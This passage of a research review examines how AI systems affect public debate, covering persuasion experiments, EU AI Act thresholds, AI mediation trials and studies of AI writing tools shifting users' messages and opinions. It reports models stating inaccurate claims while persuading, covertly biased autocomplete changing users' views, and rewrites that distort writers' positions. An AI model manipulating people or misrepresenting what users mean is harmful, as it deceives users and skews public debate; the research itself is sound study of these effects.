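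When models gave more information, it was often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

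These results support holding developers responsible, because their decisions in post-training made a large difference. They give much less support to using training computation to decide which developers to regulate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, took about $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. When a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, Llama's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably took nearly four times the threshold to train.

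Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. Part of their method weakens this conclusion because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so the small model had help from a large one.

The experiments have other limits. Participants were paid, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to discuss politics at length with a chatbot. The newest models tested date from early 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026, so persuasive ability may have risen faster since. The models were also told to persuade, which a tool that polishes emails normally is not, so the results are better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about unplanned effects on what people write.

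### Objections to the definition

Hacker and colleagues object that older and smaller models also cause harm on a mass scale. They cite image models, well behind the most advanced, that people have used to make fake nude pictures. Supporters of the Act can reply that it has other protections besides its rules on systemic risk. Since 2 December 2026 the amended Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if it lacks reasonable safeguards. This ban and an older one on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm apply regardless of the model's size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

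This reply works better for individual harm than for collective harm. The ban on manipulation requires significant harm to a person or a group, and a gradual loss of trust in messages may have no identifiable victim. Designation by impact is more promising, but the provider of a model the Commission designates must then look for systemic risks, which the definition still limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Hallucinations, for example, fit this definition badly because newer models tend to state fewer falsehoods. Hacker and colleagues think they could be included only on the narrow ground that advanced models make their remaining falsehoods more convincing. Work on the criteria for designation may also be slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists systemic-risk criteria among the Commission's lower priorities.

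Another objection is that a model can lose its status when newer ones appear, even if it is as dangerous and as widely used as before. The fixed threshold prevents much of this for now, because a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train will always be above $10^{25}$. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the provider must wait at least six months and offer new, detailed reasons before requesting a reassessment. But the Commission can raise the threshold, and says it may do so to keep singling out the most advanced models. It also mentions that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, which is a good reason to expect some risks to fall. Regulators would still need to check that people had adapted, because the release of a better model does not show this.

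So far the opposite problem has been more pressing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Raising it could also exempt an older model that millions of people still use to write to one another.

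The condition about the EU's market also fits poorly with harm to public debate. If AI systems made citizens less willing to listen to each other, businesses might lose no sales. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the condition may stem from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article on harmonising the internal market, although the Digital Services Act has the same basis and no such condition. In the Act's defence, its wording allows the market impact to come from a model's reach or from harm to society. Hacker and colleagues favour a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market possible. They admit that the wording does not settle the matter, because someone would still have to show an impact on the market, and they would delete the condition.

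Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want a threshold to provide a clear rule, lighten the burden on small firms and focus on the most likely sources of danger. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and state separately which providers have to comply. The threshold for compliance could still depend on computation, company size or a model's release date. A provider above the threshold would then have to look for widespread distortion in its model's summaries even if older models' summaries were just as distorted.

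## The view that the danger is overstated and that AI mediation can help

The third view combines two claims, and some people accept only one of them. The first is that AI will damage public debate much less than the other views predict, because people are hard to persuade and choose most of what they read. The second is that AI can help people who disagree talk to one another. Simon and Altay (2025) argue for the first claim in detail in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of research on generative AI and elections. They don't endorse the second, and call the benefits of AI for democracy "still very speculative".

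### Why it is hard to persuade a society

Thousands of AI-written false stories about a candidate can change an election only if they reach voters and affect how people vote. Simon and Altay accept that AI makes such stories cheaper to write, but they argue that it doesn't make advertising space cheaper or give voters more time to read. During a campaign, people already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few news sources they know.

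Messages that do reach people seldom change their votes. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effects. A meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

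The most important part of the argument is about demand. People with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely than others to visit websites that attack vaccines, and a small fringe who seek out false and inflammatory content account for most of the exposure to it. They can already find plenty of it online, so more supply would matter only if they wanted more than is available.

Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to realistic fakes. An old photograph with a false caption is good enough for a reader who likes its message. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can hardly improve the reputation of the person who posts a fake, however realistic it makes the image.

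Simon and Altay also question whether chatbots that people come to treat as friends would be more persuasive than long-term romantic partners. Partners have years to persuade each other, yet there is little evidence that they do. Couples agree about politics mainly because people choose partners who already share their views.

### Past alarms and the elections of 2024

When radio was new, people feared it would allow mass manipulation of public opinion, and some later believed Photoshop would leave the public unable to tell real pictures from fake ones. Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as another turn of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". They think one cause is that people consistently believe others are easier to fool than themselves.

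Earlier false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that this alarm is false. It counts for more that the sceptics committed themselves in advance. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Nearly half the world's population then had the chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and the AI content that researchers found was scarce:

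- In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.
- In the UK general election, researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes. They found 11 in the EU and French elections combined.
- On Meta's platforms, less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified during the elections was AI-generated.

These counts are more convincing for video and audio than for text. Participants in the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues could not tell AI-altered posts from human ones, so some AI-written text probably went uncounted. Simon and Altay conclude only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections. They accept that subtler effects may exist and that the warnings may have helped by making people more vigilant.

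Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms them. They think most people will still read little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to bring about at scale. But they make two exceptions. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and governments that control the development of AI may build their preferred narratives into it. The second exception closely resembles the first view's concern about shared models.

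The 2024 results also come from a time when few people got their news from AI. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which 5% did so in 2024 and 7% in 2025. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find or create election information, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

### What the sceptics' evidence leaves out

The main challenge to the claim that people resist persuasion is a set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One version of GPT-4o moved participants' political opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Argyle (2025) warned in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that such large studies point to an extensive threat of misinformation. Simon accepts in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the models can persuade, but replies that participants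 were paid to talk to them. Outside an experiment, people could ignore a chatbot they disagreed with, just as they ignore politicians they dislike.

The disagreement is largely about exposure. Simon and Altay cite research which found that ordinary campaign methods are still much easier to scale than chatbot conversations, because reaching people is expensive. That argument weakens if people bring their political questions to a chatbot themselves, because then nobody has to pay to reach them. The comparison with couples has a similar weakness, because few spouses pack a conversation with information, which is how the chatbots in those experiments persuaded best.

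The argument about demand works best for posts and websites, which people can choose or avoid, and less well when AI changes a message that someone has already chosen to read. A woman who opens a long email thread wants to know what her colleagues think, and Gmail gives her a summary. If the summary leaves out one colleague's objection, her preference for trusted sources doesn't protect her, because she already trusts the colleague whose objection is missing.

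Counting falsehoods would not reveal omissions either. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay about AI and news, notes that nobody can fact-check an article that contains no false facts but omits relevant ones. Simon and Altay do discuss the concern that AI answers present too few points of view. They say that no evidence has yet confirmed it, but that it could matter for democratic life even without swaying an election.

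Simon and Altay doubt that realistic fakes will make people distrust everything, and think it more likely that people will turn to sources they consider authoritative. They acknowledge a small German experiment in which participants found all types of media less credible after seeing a deepfake, even once they learned it was fake. But participants saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. If people do turn to familiar sources, established outlets such as the BBC would also benefit more than unknown writers whose claims are true.

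In his later piece, Simon argues that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media could do more damage than persuasion, because it could erode people's trust in those institutions and in each other. Simon is a leading sceptic about AI's effect on elections, but this argument is close to the view that the harm lies in the connected system.

### Two early trials of AI mediation

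The case that AI mediation can help rests on experiments with systems designed to improve conversations. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built an assistant that suggested rephrasings during online conversations about divisive political topics. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite, and the user could accept, change or ignore them. When one of the two people had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views in public. Neither side changed its position on policy, so the assistant made disagreement easier to tolerate without producing agreement, which is a more modest and perhaps safer aim.

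Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, aimed for agreement. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works in four steps:

1. The members of a group, usually five people, each write a private paragraph about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
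2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to decide which statements to show.
3. The members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.

The experiments included 5,734 adults in the UK. When a group member with training and the promise of a bonus acted as a rival mediator, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were not professionals.

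Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. After deliberation the score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. In an exploratory analysis, the score rose by a similar amount after rounds that the human mediator had won, so the procedure may explain the rise more than the AI does.

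The mediator's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

In a virtual citizens' assembly, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. On five questions, there was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues think people converged because they had deliberated well, but a bias toward one side in the AI mediator they all used could produce the same pattern. They tested for this and found no significant link between which way the mediator's statements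 leaned and which way a group moved. The estimate was positive but uncertain, so a small bias remains possible.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, also warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may misread those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The simulated election would then count their votes wrongly. The essay adds that designers could give minorities more weight by changing the voting rule. This option is useful, but it lets whoever runs the mediator decide how much a minority counts.

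Other critics object that members of these groups wrote to a machine and never met. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who deliberate this way lose non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships.

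### When people can leave the conversation

In both trials, the researchers decided who talked to whom. Online, people can leave a discussion they dislike and join one where everybody agrees with them. A tool that improves individual conversations might therefore not help a society where people are sorting themselves into like-minded groups.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested this with 711 people in the United States, in 80 sessions of 6 to 15. Participants in each session discussed the controversial topic on which their opinions were most evenly spread. They began in groups of three or four and talked by text in four three-minute rounds. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

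There were 20 sessions in each of four conditions:

- **No help.** Participants wrote all their own messages.
- **Individual suggestions.** GPT-4o suggested messages based on the participant's own stance. Its instructions were to reinforce that stance, "even if it is divisive".
- **Relational suggestions.** GPT-4o also received the stances of the other group members. Its instructions were to acknowledge their points, find common ground and sound cooperative, while remaining consistent with the participant's own view.
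- **Direct instruction.** Participants saw the same relational advice on the screen but received no suggested messages.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation by stance assortativity, which is the correlation between the opinions of people who are in the same group. In its standard form,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

$x_i$ is person $i$'s opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The sums cover every pair of people who share a group, with each pair counted in both orders, and $\bar{x}$ is the average opinion across those pairs. Suppose two people hold opinion 2 and two hold opinion 6. Then $r$ is 1 if each talks only to the person who agrees with them, and −1 if each talks only to someone who disagrees. A value near 0 means opinion has little to do with who talks to whom.

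With relational suggestions, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds. The change relative to no help was −0.056 per round (95% confidence interval −0.095 to −0.017). Individual suggestions had no detectable effect, with a difference from no help of −0.010 per round (95% confidence interval −0.049 to 0.029). Direct instruction left assortativity almost flat, at 0.0005 per round. Relational suggestions reduced it by 0.041 more per round than direct instruction did.

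However, individual suggestions moved the opinions of different groups further apart, though the overall correlation hardly changed. The average distance between groups grew by 0.108 points per round on the seven-point scale even without help, and individual suggestions added another 0.184.

Only 6.4% of people changed their stated opinion at any point. AI help affected which groups they moved to, but not how often they moved. About a third changed groups after each round, with no significant difference between the three main conditions. With relational suggestions, messages were more positive, including the ones participants wrote themselves, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse in the next round. Without help, people wrote less positively as the opinions around them became more distant from their own. Relational suggestions removed most of that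 decline.

This explanation is less certain than the main result, because Huq and colleagues randomly assigned the type of help but not the tone of the conversations. The comparison with direct instruction also needs some caution, because they ran those sessions about nine months after the others and so did not randomly assign participants to the instruction or the suggestions. Still, the instruction made messages slightly more positive, which suggests that participants understood it but found it hard to follow while arguing.

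### From a trial to a product

These trials show what a system can do when its designers want people to understand each other, but not that commercial products do it. Huq and colleagues note that many existing writing tools serve the individual user. In their study, participants used individual suggestions for 45% of their messages and relational ones for 37%. A company that judged its tool by how often people accepted the wording would therefore choose the individual version, which did nothing to reduce segregation.

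A general chatbot may not be a good mediator. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their small, specially trained system outperformed a much larger general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, working from written instructions. Both models are now old, and a current general model might do better. A relational tool would need to know what the other people in a conversation think. Participants in the experiment had stated their opinions in a survey, but a commercial tool would have to infer them. Huq and colleagues recognise that this raises problems of privacy and consent.

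Neither the harmful result nor the helpful one transfers directly to products. Huq and colleagues say that their individual condition resembles common forms of personalisation, but a company that sells an email tool is unlikely to tell it to be divisive. The experiment also involved anonymous strangers who talked for twelve minutes. In a family or a workplace, people can't easily change groups, and a cooperative tone that works for a few minutes might seem false after a month.

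Staying in a mixed group isn't always good for people, either. Huq and colleagues warn that continued contact can expose people to harassment, and that a tool that promotes politeness may oversimplify a disagreement or favour one culture's idea of good manners. Someone with a serious grievance may have good reasons not to sound cooperative.

Even so, the experiment shows that design can affect a whole network. The two kinds of suggestion came from the same model and differed mainly in a few lines of instructions and in whether the model knew the other members' opinions. The effect appeared even though a quarter of the participants who received relational suggestions never sent one, and three quarters used them for fewer than half of their messages. Those who relied on the AI more also sent more messages, which made its tone more common in the conversation.

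This result supports the hope that AI can help, but it also makes research on persuasion less reassuring than sceptics suggest. Measuring only opinions would have shown almost no change in these sessions, even though the pattern of who talked to whom had shifted. AI may therefore change a society's conversations without persuading many people of anything, and a company could accidentally cause such a change with an instruction it wrote for another purpose.

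## Do AI systems push people's messages in the same direction?

A tool that rewrites messages will sometimes change their meaning. How much this matters to a society, and not only to the writers, depends largely on whether the changes shift meaning in the same direction.

Suppose four people write to a newspaper about a planned bypass, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how strongly each letter supports it. Each writer asks a different friend to edit the letter, and the edits change the four scores by +6, −4, +3 and −5. Each letter then slightly misstates its writer's view, but the average score stays the same. Suppose instead that one AI tool edits all four letters, makes the same accidental changes and also adds 2 points to each score. The scores change by +8, −2, +5 and −3, and the average rises by 2.

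With more people the contrast becomes sharper. If the tool changes person $i$'s score by $b + e_i$, where $b$ is the same for everyone and $e_i$ is an independent accident that averages zero, the average change across $N$ people is

$$b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i.$$

If independent random changes typically shift a single letter by about 10 points, they change the average of a million letters by only about $10/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$ points. A 2-point shift shared by all the letters changes the average by the full 2 points, although no individual writer would notice it among random changes five times as large.

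Directional bias is an AI system's tendency to move the opinions in people's messages the same way on a given topic, as with the 2-point shift in this example. The same arithmetic applies to models from different companies. If ten popular models leaned in unrelated directions, their biases would partly cancel across a population, so competition would offer some protection, but it offers very little if all ten lean the same way.

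### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI changes people's messages in the same direction. Across its studies, 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 readers rated the texts without knowing that AI was involved.

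The main study took place in the summer of 2025 with 1,501 writers, all UK adults. For each of three political propositions, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full text. The writers edited this version until it reflected their opinion, and chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

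Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so saving effort is unlikely to explain the preference. Röttger and colleagues excluded the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own words, so the main results describe text that people might really have sent.

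Readers rated each paragraph and its author on 29 dimensions, and AI made a significant difference to all of them. These are some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI, in points |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| The writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| Clarity | +9.5 |
| The writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's political opinion was | +4.5 |
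| The writer's openness to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Anger | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed at the writers' backgrounds. Although the same people had written both versions, AI multiplied the odds that readers placed a writer in a more educated group by 5.3, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker by 4.1. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own reports and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate.

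AI made messages more extreme, but in opposite directions for supporters and opponents. For example, a supporter's paragraph might move from 60 to 65 and an opponent's from 40 to 35, which leaves the average at 50 but makes the two sides look further apart. AI shifted confidence, optimism and anger in the same direction for both sides, so averaging over many writers does not remove those changes.

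Switching to another company's model would have made little difference. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all significantly shifted readers' ratings in the same direction on 18 of the 20 qualities, and no two of them significantly shifted any quality in opposite directions. Each model's average change was between 8.6 and 8.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes were largest when a model had only the writer's rating, but they still averaged 4.8 points when it was given the full paragraph and told to rewrite it.

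AI also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions. It made writers whose own words sounded hesitant (10th percentile) sound 18.3 points more confident, compared with 2.6 points for writers who already sounded sure of themselves (90th percentile).

### Why the changes are hard to remove

The writers did not want all of these changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their acceptance of AI making them seem clearer at 80.8 on average, but their acceptance of it making them seem more politically extreme at only 35.0. To test whether writers hadn't realised what AI was doing, Röttger and colleagues recruited a new group of 669 and showed some of them a pop-up warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on either decision. However, the warnings described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to each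 writer's paragraph, so some writers may have assumed that theirs was fine.

In another study, with 769 writers, researchers tried to correct the models instead. These writers gave the AI only a list of reasons, and without any correction it made them seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, the shift was 6.2 points, but the 1.2-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

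A more elaborate method, reranking, worked better. The AI wrote ten versions of each paragraph. One model, trained on the ratings from the main study, predicted how readers would judge the position in each version, and a second predicted how they would judge the paragraph the writer would have written alone. The system then picked the version whose predicted extremity was closest to that predicted for the writer's own paragraph, penalizing versions that were too extreme more than those that were too moderate. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, less than half of what it had been.

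But choosing less extreme versions reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text from 58.9% to 48.8%. It also removed more than a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity, because paragraphs that seem confident and clear also tend to seem extreme. A company that wants users to like its text therefore has a reason not to make this correction. The tool remained useful, though, since writers still preferred its text in nearly half of cases.

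Two final studies, with 8,798 more readers, tested whether this affects how readers behave. In the first, readers received 20p in each round and could give any part of it to a paragraph's author. They believed that the gift would triple and that the author would decide how much to give back. They gave 1.56p more to authors who had used AI. In the second, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than human ones did. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. The differences were 2.49p and 2.87 points where it had changed them a lot, but only 0.58p, with no detectable difference in persuasion, where it had changed them little.

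Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself probably causes these effects. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that AI distorts impressions, because the measure of distortion includes clarity and informativeness, and AI changed the weakest paragraphs most. Part of the result may be due to clearer, more informative paragraphs being more persuasive. And if both sides of a dispute use the same tools, the extra persuasion pushes readers in both directions.

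### Which side the text favours

A push towards one side of an issue is easiest to see when the user has not taken a side. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 phrasings such as "write a blog about", all drawn from real conversations with chatbots, to make 2.49 million writing requests. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of these. When a request named an issue without taking a position, each model took one particular stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of those its stance was for or against rather than neutral.

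The models also gave similar answers to one another. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of answers and 1 means completely different ones, even the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable to China's political system than the other models were. The researchers had data on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them.

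The models mostly followed a position if the request stated one. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 79% of issues and consistently unfavourable ones on 93%. People who tell the model their opinion should therefore be less affected by its leanings than people who ask for a text before they have made up their minds.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on human-written texts about 13 contested topics. In one task, the models turned an argument into a social media post. In the other, they improved an existing post, as a LinkedIn tool did for more than two years before the company withdrew it. The models had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

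To score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), Tsirtsis and colleagues used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each one, they compared the text's numbers with the average for human texts labelled "in favor" and the average for those labelled "against". This gave five estimates of how likely the text was to be in favour, which they combined, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If $x$ is the score of the original text and $y$ the score of the AI's version, the bias is

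$$\beta = y - x.$$

A post that rose from 0.60 to 0.68 would have a bias of +0.08. The main analysis left out posts that AI had moved to the opposite side, since few users would publish them, but including them gave similar results.

In the improvement task, one Gemma model shifted posts significantly on all six topics, and in favour of every topic except atheism. The other models behaved similarly, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion, and found a moderate correlation of $r = .41$ between that opinion and the bias in its edits. Stated opinions therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable but their edits tended to move people's posts against it, which a regulator would miss by only asking the models for their opinions.

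The six topics included Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and the Gemma model made posts more favourable to both. That looks more like a general tendency towards positive language than a bias towards one party, which would fit the extra optimism that readers noticed in Röttger and colleagues' study. The scores come from software that misjudged which side about 13% of the human posts took, and no human readers checked the shifts. As a partial check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, and the scores moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

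*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then revised the same drafts with the same comments. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students had, and in a common direction. The students' changes in meaning were small and went in many different directions. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could enjoy the technology's advantages.

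Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could ask for an essay without stating theirs. Participants also chose how much to use AI, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

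Abdulhai and colleagues also examined real peer reviews from a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had judged that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that those reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether a paper was clear or important. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway, but if the AI caused the difference, a shared tendency is already affecting decisions about which research to publish.

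### From the text to the writer's own opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether biased suggestions change the writer's opinion as well as the text. They ran the experiment before most people had used a chatbot, and asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

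Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift in opinion was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is usually considered small. Few people noticed the bias, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

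*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the change. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions.

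A weakness of the 2023 study was that it relied on people's memory of their earlier opinions. In the second new experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before GPT-4 gave them biased suggestions about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved in the direction of the bias, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias before or just after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

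A possible reason is that suggestions change what writing involves. Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that people who write with AI spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas it offers. A warning doesn't restore the ideas they would have had on their own. In other tasks, knowing about possible bias does help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive in conversation when people thought it was politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that a warning reduced the mistakes people picked up from AI in an image-sorting experiment. On images where the AI had earlier given wrong advice, people who had read the warning later made errors 15% of the time, compared with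 24% for people who had not.

All three co-writing experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured opinions only shortly afterwards. They show that a tool can change its users' minds without their noticing, but not that the effect lasts or that the much weaker, unplanned biases in ordinary products also cause it.

### Similar answers and lost voices

Messages can also become more alike without favouring any side. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one in which time was a river and one in which it was a weaver.

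Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original measure of similarity was a bigger problem. It treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, but between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary.

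Some similarity remained after this correction, since the original pairs still passed the mark two to three times as often. But *Artificial Hivemind* collected no human answers for comparison, and people might also have described time as a river, which is an old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. The studies by Röttger and colleagues and by Abdulhai and colleagues are better evidence that AI makes writing more uniform, because they compared the AI's text with what people had written themselves.

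AI rewriting may affect people's individual style more than their ideas. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained software to recognise 50 bloggers by their writing. It correctly identified the author of 81.5% of new posts, but only 15% after a small AI model had rewritten them to sound clearer and more professional. For workplace emails by 20 people, accuracy fell from about 71% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had similar effects. Most of the loss in accuracy remained when the small model was asked to preserve the author's voice, but accuracy fell much less when the model corrected only grammar and spelling.

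In a test with 20 bloggers, software could identify every author from eight original posts, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, even when it was given more of them. Someone who has known a writer for years may still recognise her by what she chooses to mention. Being harder to identify would be an advantage for a whistleblower.

When an AI tool moves everyone towards one style, the people whose writing starts furthest from that style lose the most of their own. In an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. The suggestions also saved the American participants more time than the Indian participants.

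### Could a uniform push be harmless?

Some uniformity is welcome. Of the 212 issues in *IssueBench*, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, and few people would want a model to argue both sides of those. More positive messages can also help people who disagree keep talking, as they did in Huq and colleagues' experiment. Because AI helps weak writers most, an immigrant who struggles with English may get a fairer hearing from a landlord or employer.

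Readers can adjust for AI making letters sound more confident only if the shift is the same for everybody. If every letter sounded 8 points more confident than its author, people would learn to discount the confidence. But suppose that one writer's own words score 40 for confidence and another's score 80. If AI adds 18 points to the first and 3 to the second, roughly as it did for hesitant and confident writers in Röttger and colleagues' study, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 25. Readers who do not know which letters AI has rewritten cannot work out the original difference. They lose some of their ability to tell who is sure and who is guessing, including when they read letters by people who never use AI.

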